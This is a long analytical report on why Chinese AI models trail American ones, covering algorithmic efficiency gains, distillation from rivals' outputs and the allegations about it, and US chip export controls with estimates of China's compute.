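The sixtyfold estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For each level on the Artificial Analysis index, the analysis tracks the least compute any developer had used to reach it and how quickly that amount fell. The weighted average is about sixtyfold a year and the median is sixteenfold. Results for single levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which is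 a bad sign for the method. One critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result, but withdrew that objection after a rerun without them still gave a weighted average of 44-fold and a median of sixteenfold. MIRI's own forecast for the following year was twentyfold.

MIRI measures how quickly later developers can reach a level that someone has already reached, which is also the most relevant question for a follower. Reaching an existing level may be easier than advancing the frontier with the same compute. But some of the later models learned from stronger ones, so part of the measured gain comes from distillation.

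The table shows how long a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would take at different rates. In the last column, the follower's compute also grows fivefold a year, which is the historical rate for the largest models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

| Yearly fall in required compute | Time from efficiency alone | Time if the follower's compute also grows fivefold a year |
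|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 months | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 10 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 7 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 6 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

### Why are the observed lags so much shorter than two years?

The 2.1-year figure assumes the old threefold rate and a follower whose compute never grows, and these two assumptions explain most of the difference. Using Epoch AI's tenfold rate and fivefold compute growth instead gives a lag of seven months, the same as Epoch AI's average for China since 2023. The match is partly luck, because the interval around the tenfold rate is so wide. Fivefold growth may also be too high for recent years, since Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

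The lowest estimates of the lag are harder to explain this way. For a follower to stay four months behind with a tenth of the leader's compute, its effective compute (actual compute multiplied by efficiency gains) would have to grow a thousandfold a year. More likely, the compute gap between the models is smaller than tenfold, or something else is shortening the measured lag, such as distillation, training towards the tests or the leader's release delays.

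The tenfold figure is rough. Epoch AI bases it on total budgets. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Most of a developer's compute goes to experiments, so the gap in training compute between two finished models can be larger or smaller than the gap between budgets. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much, which would be about the same as the gap between budgets.

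A short lag is therefore weak evidence that a follower is unusually efficient. Ordinary efficiency gains and a growing compute budget are enough to explain a seven-month lag, and the other causes could account for the rest.

### Do efficiency gains help followers more than leaders?

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling compute needs. The access effect makes a fixed level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training a program to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect gives everyone, including the leader, a better model for the same money. By the time a follower can afford last year's frontier model, the leader has usually built a better one.

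In this account, capabilities spread to followers, but the leader stays ahead unless performance reaches a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute barely improved them after that.

Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that an improvement narrows the gap only if it helps developers with little compute more than developers with a lot. If a new algorithm cuts everyone's compute needs to a third, a developer with ten times as much compute as a rival keeps that tenfold advantage. Published research doesn't clearly narrow the gap, because OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers too. Inventing new methods may even favour the leader, since testing ideas takes a lot of compute. The best counterargument is that scarce compute encourages developers to use it efficiently, and that a small developer can try a risky method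 because a failed training run costs it less.

Some improvements favour the leader. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so its advantage grew about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. If a new invention followed the same pattern at today's scale, it would turn a tenfold gap in compute into a 26-fold gap in effective compute. It is far from certain that one would, because the experiments were at least a million times smaller than the largest current training runs.

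Data on finished models also suggest that compute matters most at the top. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separated the effect of compute on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, from the effects of progress shared across developers and each developer's own techniques. Ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. If the leader scored 80%, a follower with equally good techniques and a tenth of the compute would score about 64%.

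Compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Efficiency mattered much more far below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a low fixed score fell fiftyfold. This is the pattern we would expect from Pilz and colleagues' two effects. Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without enough compute will probably fall behind at the frontier. Chinese developers have not clearly fallen behind since, though the data end just as reasoning models were spreading and can't show how much difference those models made.

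### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the returns to compute diminish so quickly that a large advantage in spending eventually stops mattering. They measure models by their loss, which is how badly a model predicts text:

loss = 1,070 × compute^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can push the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above that floor, so the improvements keep shrinking.

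"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" compares a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every model. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year), so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's fourteenfold. With these numbers, the difference in loss between their models widens for a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero.

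But in this model, the meek developer's lag grows by almost six months a year. After ten years, it has as much effective compute as the leader had after 5.2 years, so it is 4.8 years behind. The difference in loss still disappears, because being years behind affects loss less and less.

Chinese developers' budgets grow, so they are not meek in this sense. A follower that always had a tenth of the leader's effective compute would stay the same number of months behind if the leader's compute grew steadily. But the difference in loss between their models would shrink from the start.

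*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by three of the same researchers and two others, narrows the claim. It proves that the gap must eventually disappear on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, but can last forever on a measure without one. In chess, for example, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so more compute barely improves a program's win rate against humans, but it can still help against other programs.

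The ECI behaves more like a measure with no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues note that its underlying capability scale rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so a tenfold compute advantage adds about the same number of points at any level. If a gap shrinks on percentage scores but not on the ECI, it is probably because scores are nearing the tests' maximum.

Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn by trial and error, because such models can go beyond predicting human text. In their data, the gap between the best models and cheap-to-run ones had narrowed quickly, but the gap between the best models and small ones appeared to be constant or even growing.

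### Cheap imitation

*Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995) examines a similar problem in the economic growth of countries. In its model, discoveries in the leading economies drive long-run growth everywhere. Followers grow faster at first because copying is cheaper than inventing over some range, but copying tends to become more expensive as they go on, which slows their growth.

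A simplified version with invented numbers shows why such a follower can stop gaining before it catches the leader. Say the leader makes one advance a month, and every month the follower copies a fifth of the advances it lacks. When the follower is 14 advances behind, it copies almost three a month and gains quickly. When it is five behind, it copies one a month, as many as the leader adds, so the gap stays at five. If the leader then makes three extra advances at once, the gap jumps to eight and falls back to about six within half a year.

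A follower in this position could get closer by copying faster, but it could overtake only by making advances of its own.

### Which theory fits the record?

China's lag on the ECI fell sharply in 2024 and has been roughly flat since. Pilz and colleagues' account implies a flat lag if the ratio between the two sides' compute stays about the same. Epoch AI weakly favours this explanation, although the gap in training compute has grown somewhat. In February 2026, Lambert also saw a steady gap of about six months between open and closed models, and was surprised that the American labs' much larger resources had not widened it.

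Chinese developers had to speed up to keep the lag steady. Epoch AI found that frontier progress became 90% faster in April 2024, so a follower that kept its old pace would have fallen further behind. The best Chinese ECI score rose by 18 points between R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The best public American score rose by about 18 points between o1 and Fable 5, over almost exactly the same length of time. The scores come from different versions of the index, so the match is approximate.

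There is little sign of the convergence that diminishing returns would bring. Epoch AI estimated a slightly larger average ECI gap between open and closed models for early 2026 than it had in October 2025. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached an ECI of 166 in September, almost nine points above Kimi K3. This doesn't refute Gundlach and colleagues, whose argument concerns the long run and a different measure, but it means that diminishing returns can't explain much of the narrowing so far.

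The gap fell sharply in 2024. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 accounts for part of that fall, and imitation best explains the rest. Chinese developers started far behind, with many known methods left to adopt, and gained less once they had adopted them. Imitation can also explain why the gap widens after a breakthrough such as reasoning and then narrows again, as in SemiAnalysis's account of successive eras. The evidence for these cycles is weaker, because irregular release dates alone would make the gap rise and fall.

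If this is right, followers' own efforts can keep the lag at several months but probably won't eliminate it. Lambert thinks open models could take the lead only through a fundamental innovation, such as a hundredfold cut in the cost of training. Epoch AI expects leading developers to get more and more research help from their own models, which could lengthen the lag even if the ratio of compute stays the same.

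## How much do followers gain by training on rivals' outputs?

Distillation probably lets a follower reach a given level of ability with several times less compute, which could shorten its lag by three to five months. This estimate is rough, and outsiders don't know the gain for any one Chinese model. The evidence that Chinese developers have trained on American models' outputs is much stronger than the evidence on how much it helped them.

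### From a rival's answers to a better model

The developer has a stronger model, the teacher, answer a large set of prompts. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers token by token, which is called supervised fine-tuning. According to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, datasets for this step have usually held about a million prompts. Good prompts are now often harder to get than good answers.

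"Distillation" originally meant a narrower method, introduced in 2015, in which a student model learned to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. Today developers usually have only the teacher's text, so Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* prefers to call the practice "training on synthetic data."

The teacher can also grade the student's attempts at a task against a list of criteria, and further training then makes highly graded behaviour more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. The analyst Ben Thompson has argued that distillation now happens during this stage and is becoming more important. Lambert disagrees, arguing that strong models such as Fable 5 cost too much to use this way and that AI graders are unreliable.

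### What a student can learn

Style and format carry over easily. Lambert thinks this is why some Chinese models say they are Claude: the phrase turns up regularly in the answers they trained on. Solutions to familiar kinds of problem carry over too. DeepSeek showed this openly with its own R1, whose answers it used to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI lists the results on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and a science test (GPQA):

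| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored nearly as high as R1 on MATH but 22 points lower on GPQA. Much of that contrast arises because both models scored close to the maximum on MATH, which leaves little room for a gap in points. R1's odds of a right answer were 2.8 times the student's on MATH and 2.6 times on GPQA, so its lead was similar on both. A single easy benchmark can therefore make distillation look more effective than it is.

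Broad knowledge is harder to pass on, at least to a small student. OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse than their full-sized versions on tests of recall. Skills that the teacher learned through long trial and error are also hard to pass on, because a transcript of a successful attempt leaves out the thousands of failures that shaped it. The follower still has to build its own practice environments and run the reinforcement learning. Lambert describes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process, most useful when a model enters a new subject.

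### How much is it worth?

Epoch AI interprets the R1 experiment as showing that the student models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given GPQA score, and orders of magnitude less for MATH. It distrusts such large savings on single benchmarks, so it also looked at Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Overall, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce compute several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but not by the tenfold that many Chinese developers would need.

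The savings may depend heavily on how much access the follower has to the teacher model. In Alibaba's tests for Qwen3, a student model trained to copy the teacher's finished answers scored 55.0% on AIME, a math test. A student whose own attempts were guided by the teacher scored 74.4%, using a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning took. The usual version of this second method needs the teacher's internal probabilities, which Alibaba had because it owned both models. Microsoft researchers have since made a version that needs only the teacher's text.

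The efficiency arithmetic turns a compute saving into months. If the follower's effective compute grows fiftyfold a year (tenfold from better algorithms and fivefold from more compute), a threefold saving is worth

12 × log 3 / log 50 ≈ 3.4 months

and a fivefold saving is worth 4.9 months. If Moonshot saved threefold on Kimi K3, its July lag on the ECI would have been about eight or nine months without distillation, rather than 4.4 to 5.3. The calculation probably counts some of the gain twice, since distillation is itself one of the reasons post-training has become more efficient.

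Some writers think the benefit is smaller. Lambert expects it to keep falling because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls a frontier model's outputs a fantastic start for teaching reasoning, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that cutting off all access to rivals' outputs would temporarily set back some developers, especially independent ones, because large companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

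Anthropic takes the opposite view. Its *2028* (May 2026) argues that the US and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in the chip controls and disrupting distillation. The estimate doesn't separate the effects of the two measures, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models.

### What American companies and agencies allege

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. On 12 February 2026 it told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Lawfare reports that Google has described a case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

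Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. In June it accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. A third set of allegations followed in September, and 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026) gives the new counts for Moonshot and DeepSeek.

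| Developer | Anthropic's report | Period of activity | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Not given | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | 22 April–5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | May–July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September 2026 | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

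Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that the timing fitted the company's published product plans. The evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check the underlying records.

The September report also alleges that Moonshot sent customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as Kimi's. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* puts the number of requests at nearly 300,000 in one instance. Real customers' requests would be useful training material because good prompts are hard to find. The practice could also distort benchmark results if a tester's questions went to Claude, though nothing in the allegation suggests that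 this happened. Testers can rule it out by running the downloaded weights themselves.

On 8 September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named those four developers, along with StepFun and Z.ai, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say that the activity began by late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the six companies' strategy.

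The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, almost seven months after R1 came out. The list may cover later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 can't have contributed to the original R1, which brought the gap to its low in January 2025.

The White House had made a more modest claim in April. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of the American originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

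### Denials, and distillation by American developers

Most of the denials have come from the Chinese government rather than the companies. China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations had "no factual or legal basis" and threatened countermeasures. NDTV Profit reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the September report and that DeepSeek did not immediately respond. In February, none of the three accused developers had responded by the time TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

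Anthropic's head of threat research told Bloomberg that the company had seen improvements from distilling its own models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, reports that the American developer Thinking Machines used outputs from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. Sequoia notes that this was legal because Kimi is open, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the same use of their models. The dispute is therefore more about permission and scale than about the technique.

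### Do the exchanges explain the models?

The alleged campaigns by MiniMax and Moonshot were big enough to matter. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 tokens per exchange. Distilling R1 took only about 4 billion tokens, or around 500,000 exchanges at that rate. Moonshot's February total was more than six times that number of exchanges. DeepSeek's was less than a third of it, and Lambert suspects that DeepSeek was only running a small experiment or getting an internal model started.

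The volume of data is a poor predictor of model performance. In the February figures, MiniMax made almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, yet Moonshot's K2.5 was the best Chinese model on the ECI at the time. Anthropic's counts then rose steeply, while China's lag on the ECI stayed roughly flat until July. If distillation were the main reason for the small gap, a large increase should have narrowed it further. This evidence is only suggestive, since Anthropic may have become better at spotting the campaigns, and models trained on the summer's data would have come out later.

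The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to attribute a model's gains to distillation. In July, Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, said the distillation claim lacked evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

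Greenblatt's result suggests that K3 trained on text from Claude. It doesn't show which Claude model wrote the text or how much K3 learned from it, and some of the text could have come from ordinary web pages that quote Claude.

Fable 5 came out only five weeks before K3, and Lambert concludes that it probably had no impact on K3. But the three agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3. Both could be nearly right if Moonshot collected a lot of data but had time to use it only in a late round of fine-tuning. Moonshot had far more time to use data from older Claude models, which the agencies also list.

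### Every release is also a teacher

Releasing a stronger model raises the public frontier and gives followers better outputs to train their next models on. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. By contrast, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use.

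A follower that trains on a leader's outputs shortens its development lag, but the lag would grow again if the leader stopped releasing models. Distillation does little to help a follower overtake the leader, because the best training material becomes available only after the leader has moved ahead.

How much the lag would grow depends on whether followers need the best teacher. Lambert points out that the strongest model often isn't the best to learn from. Developers of fully open models have struggled to improve results by switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller model sometimes works better. The best open models are also now strong enough to serve as teachers. Interconnected likewise doubts that limiting access to models such as Mythos would change much, because not every Chinese developer needs to train on their outputs.

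### Have the defences worked?

AI labs try to keep distillers out or to make their models' answers less useful to them. Anthropic tightened its checks on education, security-research and start-up accounts in February, and built systems to detect suspicious patterns across many accounts. The Insider reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared information on distillation attempts since April through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

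Hiding a model's full reasoning may matter more. Lambert says that answers without the reasoning behind them are very hard to train on, so a distiller that can't get the reasoning loses much of the benefit. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the three agencies also recommend that developers limit the depth of reasoning they show to suspected distillers, vary the answers or switch those users to a weaker model without telling them. Honest customers suspected by mistake might get worse answers without knowing why.

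These measures had not stopped the collection by the summer. Anthropic counted about 80 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks of July as in the whole campaign it reported in February, and it says Chinese developers keep finding new ways to extract Claude's reasoning. The counts don't measure whether the data had become less useful.

The gap widened in the autumn, but this is weak evidence that the defences slowed DeepSeek and others, because new American releases and the rebuilt Artificial Analysis index also widened it.

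## What do chip export controls do to the gap?

American chip controls probably lengthen China's lag by a few months. This estimate is rough because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without the controls. Chinese companies have also got around many of the rules by smuggling chips or renting them abroad.

### From fewer chips to a longer lag

A developer uses its chips to train new models, run experiments and serve customers. A shortage affects customers first. As soon as demand exceeds capacity, the developer has to limit use, raise prices or take chips away from research.

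The effect on training comes later. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) assumes that four months pass between the sale of a chip and its first use in a data centre. The developer then has to train, test and release a model. Lost experiments take the longest to affect models, because a method that nobody discovers this year would have improved next year's models.

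A shortage of chips for serving customers barely affects benchmark scores at first, because testing a model requires only one working copy. The shortage may eventually lower scores, since a developer with fewer customers has less money for its next model. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

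Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same theoretical arithmetic speed. This unit suits training better than running models, which also depends on how fast a chip moves data in and out of its memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

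### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the controls. Its rule of 7 October 2022 covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly than its A100 and H100 but did arithmetic at roughly the same speed.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test, which extended the controls to these chips. The main limit became a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The limit was about 30% of an H100's TPP of about 15,800, and lower for chips with high performance for their area.

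Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many of each chip China bought legally.

| Nvidia chip | When China could buy it | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020–October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 and H800 | October 2022–October 2023 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
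| H20 | 2024–April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The last row understates what China gained, because the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at serving users, according to ChinaTalk. If so, the H20s could serve at least as many users as 1.5 million H100s, though they added much less to China's training capacity.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment and extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which leading AI chips need.

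The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025. It would have capped chip imports for a large middle group of countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, partly to stop chips reaching China through them. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) puts each country's cap at about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

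The US began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter to July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

Something similar happened with the H200, a much stronger chip. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) created a way to license its export to China. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States and require buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

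Three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. But ChinaTalk found that orders were held up in the regulatory process in the spring. Some of China's shortage is also Beijing's choice. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* reports that Beijing has told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive said in May that the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market.

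### How much compute does China have?

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI calculated these shares from customs records and data on Chinese production. China got 18% of the chips by number, but its chips are weaker on average. The American share of compute rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's data.

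Other estimates differ partly because they count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the US share of the performance of known AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips, estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

These shares don't include chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. ChinaTalk's spring 2026 estimate counts those chips and suggests that renting abroad may be the companies' largest single source of compute.

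| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 14% of the 20 million sold by leading chip designers. A second ChinaTalk writer also got 2.8 million, starting from the work that Chinese AI has to do instead of the supply of chips. The match is encouraging, but the second method involves even more guesswork. The rental figure is especially uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it anywhere between 670,000 and 9 million.

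Smuggling is nearly as hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations, which covered almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI made one estimate by adjusting the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and another from the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells. Combining the two gives 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the compute inside China.

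Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

### The Horinger comparison

Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then worked out which Huawei chips were probably inside. They estimated its computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Given the uncertainty in the Horinger figure alone, the share could be from 3% to 12%.

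The comparison shows how much more concentrated computing power the United States has, but it is a poor guide to the gap between models. SpaceX owns the largest site, yet Anthropic and OpenAI have made better models. Horinger is also big enough to train a very capable model. At 30% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, its chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer operations than that. A developer would find it harder to get enough chips to do that run while also running hundreds of experiments and serving millions of customers.

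*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States has a roughly sixteenfold advantage in the compute used to train its leading models. The institute calculates that this would put China about 13 months behind without distillation, which recovers about half that time. If effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, as in the earlier efficiency calculation, a sixteenfold disadvantage amounts to a lag of only about 8.5 months.

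### Can Huawei fill the gap?

Huawei trails Nvidia in both the number and the quality of its chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's expected output for the year comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

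High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck in Huawei's AI chip production, and much of the company's supply has come from abroad. A teardown of its 910C, the leading Chinese chip of 2025, found processors made by Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied that year, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

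Huawei has found partial ways around the shortage. One version of the Ascend 950 uses a slower, more plentiful kind of memory and handles reading the user's prompt, the part of serving a model that least needs fast memory. Huawei also links hundreds of chips into one system to make up for the weakness of each. But its software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably reach a smaller share of their theoretical speed than Nvidia's do.

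Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because demand inside China is so strong, according to Shilov (2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). This is consistent with a real shortage of AI chips in China, though Beijing's limits on Nvidia imports also push buyers towards Huawei.

### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced American chips legally in other countries. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says Chinese firms dominated the rental market in South-East Asia.

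A BIS rule took effect on 19 November. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies.

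Exporters also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need licences, with narrower exceptions. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The licence requirement does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

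Moonshot rents the chips it trains on, mostly abroad, and usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects that losing all access to overseas compute would stretch that interval to a year or more, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Kimi K4 might then not arrive until around the middle of 2027. ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese developers could use rented foreign chips for large training runs, because data takes longer to travel long distances. Moonshot's experience suggests that they can, since the chips in a training run need fast connections to one another but not to the developer in China.

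Z.ai's delays, which Tom's Hardware blamed on a lack of chips, are weaker evidence that the controls work. According to the Reuters report behind that claim, GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters and was planned for November, was late partly because American developers had got better at preventing distillation. The chip rule could push the launch into 2027, but it can hardly have caused a delay that began before it affected existing rental contracts. The anonymous source did not say what else delayed the model, so an earlier chip shortage may have contributed.

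### Do the controls explain China's lag?

Supporters of the controls can point out that China's lag has stopped shrinking while the American share of new compute has grown. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can also sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so Chinese buyers evidently want more chips than they can get legally.

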